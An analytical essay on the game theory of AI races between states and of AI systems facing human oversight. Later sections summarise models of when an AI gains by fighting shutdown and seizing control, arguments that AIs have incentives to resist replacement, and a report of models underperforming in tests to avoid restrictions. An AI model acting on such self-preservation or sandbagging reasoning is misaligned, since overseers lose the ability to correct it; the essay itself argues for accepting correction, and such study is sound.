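Critics also say the proposal lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja offer fully autonomous AI research as one, and argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit is. The comparison is imperfect because a country knows when its power grid has failed, but rivals may disagree about when research has become fully autonomous, since AI systems take it over gradually.

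Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defense. It can be both, because coercion describes how a threat works, not whether it is justified. The more practical worry is that states may carry out the threat. In the one-shot game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), sabotage is the best choice for both the United States and China. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

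### How likely a preventive war is

Another RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of open war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

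The second finding makes sense if AGI brings military strength. A state that already has AGI can expect an attack to succeed with fewer losses than a state that is behind, which would have to attack a stronger rival. The leader may therefore be as dangerous as the states that fear it.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the argument for MAIM, because governments may sabotage each other without going to war. The nuclear record also suggests caution about open attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

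According to the RAND research quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), leaders are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but officials who are kept uninformed might discover the problem late and have little time to check their fears.

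The Perry World House chapter is less optimistic than Burdette and Demelash because the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The chapter also warns of "flash wars", in which automated systems react to one another and cause serious harm before people can intervene. Such a war could start even if no leader had decided a preventive attack was worthwhile.

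### Deploying first

A state that can't stop its rival's AI project may try to finish its own first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this race between two states. In the paper, "preemption" means deploying an AI system before the rival does, not attacking the rival.

The system costs *I* and works as intended with probability *π*. If it works, the first state to deploy wins a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The state that deploys first can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the state that waits while its rival deploys can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better than letting the rival do so whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

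Tan compares this with a nuclear first strike. In that case *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Waiting is safe as long as each side's weapons deter the other. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is above

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth 120 when *π* is 0.5, but only about 22 when *π* is 0.9.

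| Chance of success (*π*) | Prize needed for a nuclear strike, *D* = 100 | Prize needed for a nuclear strike, *D* = 1,000 | Prize needed to deploy AI first, any *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 122 | 11 |

The nuclear figures show why it would be dangerous for AI to make submarines easy to find. A first strike would be more likely to succeed, so even a modest gain could seem worth a war.

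In the AI race, waiting offers less safety because a failed system harms both states, whichever deployed it. Suppose the prize is 60 and *π* is 0.5. A state that deploys first can expect 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, but if its rival deploys first, it can expect −50. It therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens for any prize between 20 and 120. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

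But the calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys and both get 0. If the state thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, waiting is worth −50*q*, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 0.6. If the catastrophe's harm were 1,000 instead of 100, *q* would have to be above 0.96. The risk of a larger catastrophe can therefore lead both states to wait if each thinks the other might.

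Tan's result is best read as describing a race in which each side is nearly certain that the other will deploy. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, states choose whether to race, and they can cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

A state's confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of working and its rival's has a 40% chance. If *D* is 100, deploying first reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The state would then deploy first even if there were no prize. Both states can believe they are the more careful one, but at least one would be wrong.

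Tan proposes sharing the prize. With *I* at 10, *D* at 100 and *π* at 0.5, the states would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser received about 45% of the prize. But the winner might refuse to share, and if it had a decisive advantage, nobody could force it to. Inspections could help while both states were far from success. But Tan expects that near the end, a state that saw its rival about to deploy would rush out its own system.

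### If the loser can still retaliate

Tan assumes the losing state has no second strike, meaning it can't retaliate once the winner's AI works. This is the first premise of the case for acting now, so the doubts about it apply here too. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines might lose the AI race and still be able to destroy the winner's cities.

Suppose the loser would retaliate half the time after a successful deployment, at a cost of 100 to the winner. With *π* at 0.5, deploying first would require a prize above 70 instead of 20. In Tan's terms, the loser's weapons act like a cost that only the winner bears, so it doesn't cancel out.

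A state would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war just because its rival had deployed a better AI system. It would have much more reason to retaliate if the rival used the system to threaten its survival. Nuclear weapons therefore probably do more to deter the winner from abusing its lead than to stop it from deploying first. But if they force the winner to leave the loser 30% of the prize, the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile still rises from 20 to 50.

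### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals not to attack if it seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage. It would have to show restraint, which they define as not threatening another country's survival even if AI made that easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even winning a war could do the country extreme harm.

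Such a promise has two weaknesses. First, a penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it much richer and stronger. Second, a president who sincerely promises restraint can't guarantee that a successor will keep the promise, and may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, including the tied hands and sunk costs that states also use to show resolve:

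- **Tying hands:** If an aggressive leader would gain 200 by dominating other states, breaking a public promise has to do at least 200 worth of damage to the government's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might have lost the power to do so.
- **Sunk costs:** If avoiding a war saves the government 40, a restrained leader would pay up to 40 to send the signal. An aggressive leader would pay up to 240, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 200. Rivals therefore can't tell the two apart.
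- **Installment costs:** The government commits to future payments that it will make whatever it does. An aggressive leader would accept these for the same reason.
- **Reducible costs:** The government pays now and recovers the money only if it keeps its promise. For example, it could place AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

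Reducible costs seem the most promising because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. But the chips would have to be worth as much as the gains from domination, and a state with a decisive advantage might take them back by force.

A stronger option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action very difficult or impossible. The United States could, for example, build AI systems that can't design new weapons or that refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need to check that no secret systems lacked the restriction, and that permitted research wouldn't lead to weapons. The restriction would have to carry over to every later generation of AI, which could make it harder to correct a system that had gone wrong.

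Limits on particular weapons may be easier to check. A missile could disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, and it would need only its own location to do so. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack would have to detect the attack, and both sides would have reason to give it false data.

In the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow and giving Congress more control over first strikes. But one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an AI-run strike that ended within days could have fallen outside it. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close.

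Partial reassurance could still prevent a war. In the earlier example, if *p* and *w* are 0.8 and a war costs 40, a rival should attack only if it thinks the chance of coercion is above 0.625. The United States therefore only has to bring the rival's estimate below that level. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then. Similarly, a dominant economy can limit its own demands to give others less reason to leave.

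States can also make themselves less vulnerable to a rival's lead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends combining restraint and assurance with resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand AI-enabled threats instead of trying to win or slow the race. If such preparations let a state keep half of what it values after a rival used its advantage, the state would gain at most 32 by attacking the rival when *p* and *w* are 0.8, so a war in which it lost 40 would never be worthwhile. Resilience is probably the safest of these responses, because it is useful even if no state gains a decisive advantage.

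### What governments promised in autumn 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could help prevent a mistaken attack, for instance by letting one side explain that an AI system had acted without orders.

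Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

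On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

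These statements mainly address the fear that people will lose control of AI, and do much less about the fear that a government in full control of its AI will use it to dominate others. None of them limits what the leading state may do with its advantage or sets a penalty for breaking a promise. In Patell and Guest's terms, they are mostly cheap talk, although regular meetings could help the two sides negotiate something stronger.

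Other public statements may make reassurance harder. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival that takes this literally has reason to believe that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States wants one.

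## AI systems that expect to be restricted by people

Governments that promise to keep people in control of AI assume that people will be able to stop or change a system that goes wrong. A system that plans ahead may expect to be stopped or changed and adjust its behavior in advance. It might have an incentive to do so even if it should not.

### Oversight and coercion

Most corrections of AI systems are closer to what Schelling called brute force than to coercion, because developers can switch off or retrain a system without its agreement. Developers coerce a system only when they use the prospect of such measures to change what it does, for example by warning that they will retrain it unless it drops a task.

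Even then, the warning may be legitimate. The best argument for accepting correction is that people can't yet check what a system's goals are. Suppose people want to correct 100 systems that are all sure their goals are good, and 95 are right. Each needless correction loses 1 unit of value, and each flawed system that escapes correction does 100 units of harm. The total loss is 95 if all the systems accept correction, and 500 if they all resist because they are sure of their goals. A system with good goals can't exempt itself by saying that it is right, because the flawed systems would say the same.

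This argument covers only people with a legitimate claim to oversee the system, so it doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the model. It also doesn't require a system to do whatever it is told, since a system can refuse to help with a crime and still let people shut it down.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from incentives instead. They count shutdown, retraining and total control as human "attacks" on an AI because each keeps the AI from pursuing its goals. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. Being replaced would keep the first system from achieving its goals, so that system has a reason to prevent it, whether or not we call it an attack.

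This is a plausible prediction about a system with conflicting goals, but it doesn't show that the system would be entitled to resist, just as a burglar's incentive to avoid arrest doesn't entitle him to resist it. The prediction is still useful to the people in charge, because it suggests that threats would do little to control a system that expects to be shut down whatever it does.

### A model of confrontation

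*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when an AI would gain by fighting human control. The AI receives a reward of 1 in each period that it runs, and in each period people shut it down for good with probability *p*. The AI can instead give up *C* units of reward once to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. If it values next period's reward at a fraction *γ* of this period's, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) and fighting is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

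The table shows the results for a very patient AI, with *γ* at 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown each period | Value of cooperating | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | It never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

A less patient AI has less reason to fight. When *γ* is 0.9 and the chance of shutdown is 10%, fighting is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is less than about 3.7. When *γ* is 0.5, fighting isn't worthwhile even with no penalty and a 50% chance of shutdown.

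Saklakov then lets people choose as well. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Saklakov ranks most of the outcomes without giving them numbers.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Both do well | The AI takes control, which is a disaster for people |
| **People shut it down first** | People lose its benefits and the AI gets nothing | Both suffer a costly conflict |

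There are two possible equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither side would change on its own. If the AI would be worse off fighting people who trust it, they can safely trust it and peace is stable. If it would gain or break even, people should expect a fight and shut it down first. The AI expects this and has no reason to cooperate, so conflict follows.

Suspicion can move the parties from peace to conflict. Suppose the patient AI would lose 20 in a fight. Fighting would leave it worse off overall if the chance of shutdown were 0.1%, but better off if people became nervous and raised the chance to 1%. Saklakov keeps this chance, *p*, fixed in the model, but notes that an AI expecting an imminent shutdown would have more reason to fight. Larger losses from fighting move the parties back towards peace, as do goals that make harming or disobeying people a loss for the AI.

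### How far to trust the model

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, then with a 1% chance of shutdown and a cost of 1, the patient AI should fight only if its chance of success is above about 52%. People can therefore keep the peace by staying able to stop the system, even if they can't change what it wants. But an AI whose chances were improving might have reason to wait, which the model doesn't allow for. Its cooperation today would then reveal little about what it would do later, just as a rising state can seem satisfied until it is strong.

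The paper also argues that an AI with almost any goal would avoid being shut down, unless its goals penalized harming people. This relies on a theorem about goals picked at random, which isn't how developers pick them. The theorem is a good reason not to ignore the problem in training, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown.

Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but argues elsewhere in the paper that checking whether a complex AI would gain by fighting may take more computation than anyone can manage. People would then have to act on suspicion and would sometimes shut down a harmless system. Saklakov describes this as a confrontation, but if the system accepts the shutdown, there is no fight and people lose only the benefits it would have brought.

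The conflict equilibrium also depends on the AI's payoff from fighting a shutdown that has already begun. The paper gives the AI 0 for accepting the shutdown and a "low" payoff for fighting it. If that payoff is below 0, the AI does better by accepting, and mutual conflict is no longer stable.

Finally, the model has only one AI and one human authority. Saklakov warns that if there were several human groups, one of them might offer an AI rewards for its loyalty, which could give even a fairly safe system a reason to turn on the others.

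### Trading with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think the law could make peace between people and AIs more likely. In their starting model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

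Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down or have their goals changed would not solve this, for two reasons. First, to make obedience worthwhile, people would have to leave the AI with more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves. That is possible if a lone attacker gets 5,000, but not if it gets 3,999. Second, people would have a reason to withdraw the right later, because they lose whatever it gives the AI. A dominant state's promise of restraint is hard to believe for the same reason.

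They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack, since an attack might destroy the courts, but they could enforce small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from attacking.

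If the parties value the future less than the present, more trades won't always make trading better than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say they will. If each side values the next trade at 99.9% of this one, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94% of this one, or more than 94% if each trade is worth 300. The argument therefore needs very patient parties or very valuable trades. Patience also gives Saklakov's AI more reason to secure its future by force, whereas it gives Salib and Goldstein's trading AI more to lose by destroying its partner.

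The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from people. For example, Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. This may not carry over to AI systems, which might soon need little that people can sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that was better at everything would gain by leaving its least valuable tasks to people, unless keeping people alive used up something it needed more, such as energy. Even with these rights, an AI that expected an attack would still do best to attack, so peace would also require both sides to expect it.

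### Smaller promises

Without any change in the law, a developer could make more modest promises, such as to store a retired system's weights or finish a project the system was working on. In Saklakov's model, such promises would reduce what the AI loses in a shutdown. If the patient AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown and a promise preserves 60% of what it would lose, fighting is worthwhile only if the AI would lose less than about 19 by fighting, compared with 49 without the promise. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep the promise, the limit is about 34.

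A developer would therefore need a record of keeping such promises, much as a record of restraint made China's assurances more believable in the survey by Cebul and colleagues. Promises that are easy to keep are also easier to believe. A developer has little reason to break a promise to store a copy of the weights, because storage costs little and people can still shut the system down.

### What could go wrong with rights and promises

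The value of any offer depends on what the system wants, which people can't verify. For example, an offer to store its weights is worth nothing to a system that cares only about finishing a task. Salib and Goldstein answer that their proposal depends only on how AIs behave, which people can observe. But a system might trade honestly for years because it is still too weak to do anything else.

Payments might also reward threats. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to reduce conflict only with AIs strong enough to put up a serious fight. If developers made better offers to systems that seemed likely to resist, systems would gain by seeming dangerous, just as ransoms encourage kidnappers. It would be safer to offer every system the same terms in advance and to tie any reward to something useful, such as reporting its own mistakes.

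The most serious objection is that people could lose control of AIs that have rights. An AI that owned property could buy computing power and influence until nobody could contain it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger. They would deny AIs the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, and they suggest making AIs disclose how they use computing power. But a right to sue for deliberate destruction could still restrict a developer's freedom to shut down a system.

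They argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because in their model conflict is practically certain without rights. That result depends on the payoffs they chose, and they accept that other games might describe the situation. If both sides already preferred peace, rights would bring less benefit and still carry the risk. They also think it might be wise to ban such systems until developers can make them safe, but they see many obstacles to a ban.

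Their totals give an AI's success at unwanted goals the same value as people's own success, so they rank peace, at 6,000, above the 5,000 that people get by correcting an AI that doesn't resist. If the AI's goals have no value in themselves, correction without resistance is the best outcome in the table. The ranking might change if AI systems could suffer, though philosophers disagree about whether they can. People would then owe them decent treatment, but it wouldn't follow that each system may decide for itself when to resist.

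### Training systems to accept correction

Developers can also try to build systems that don't treat correction as a loss. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its GPT models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

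OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds a principle on supporting human oversight that no instruction in a conversation can override, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Models should cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them. A model's judgment may be wrong even when it is confident, so it doesn't override legitimate decisions by the people responsible. Models must not obstruct human control of future models either, and should express disagreement through proper channels. The previous version, from August, already barred models from aiming to escape shutdown but had no separate principle on oversight.

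In Saklakov's model, a system that followed this principle would be worse off if it fought, however likely it was to win, so people could trust it without giving it property or contracts. It would also be safer than a system that cooperates only because it would lose a fight, since it would have no reason to change its behavior as it became stronger.

But the Model Spec describes an aim, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character. Developers using either approach still have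 to find out whether the training worked.

In tests, models have sometimes underperformed when good results would lead to restrictions. To make tests more informative, the Model Spec instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even during training or a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that the instruction should cover all effects of an action, not only side effects. A model could follow either version in tests and still behave differently elsewhere, so developers have good reason to keep the ability to shut it down.

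Developers also have a reason to listen when a system objects. In the earlier example, 95 of the 100 corrections were unnecessary. A system that explains its disagreement and then accepts the decision gives people a chance to avoid some of those corrections, without making it harder to correct the five systems that need it.
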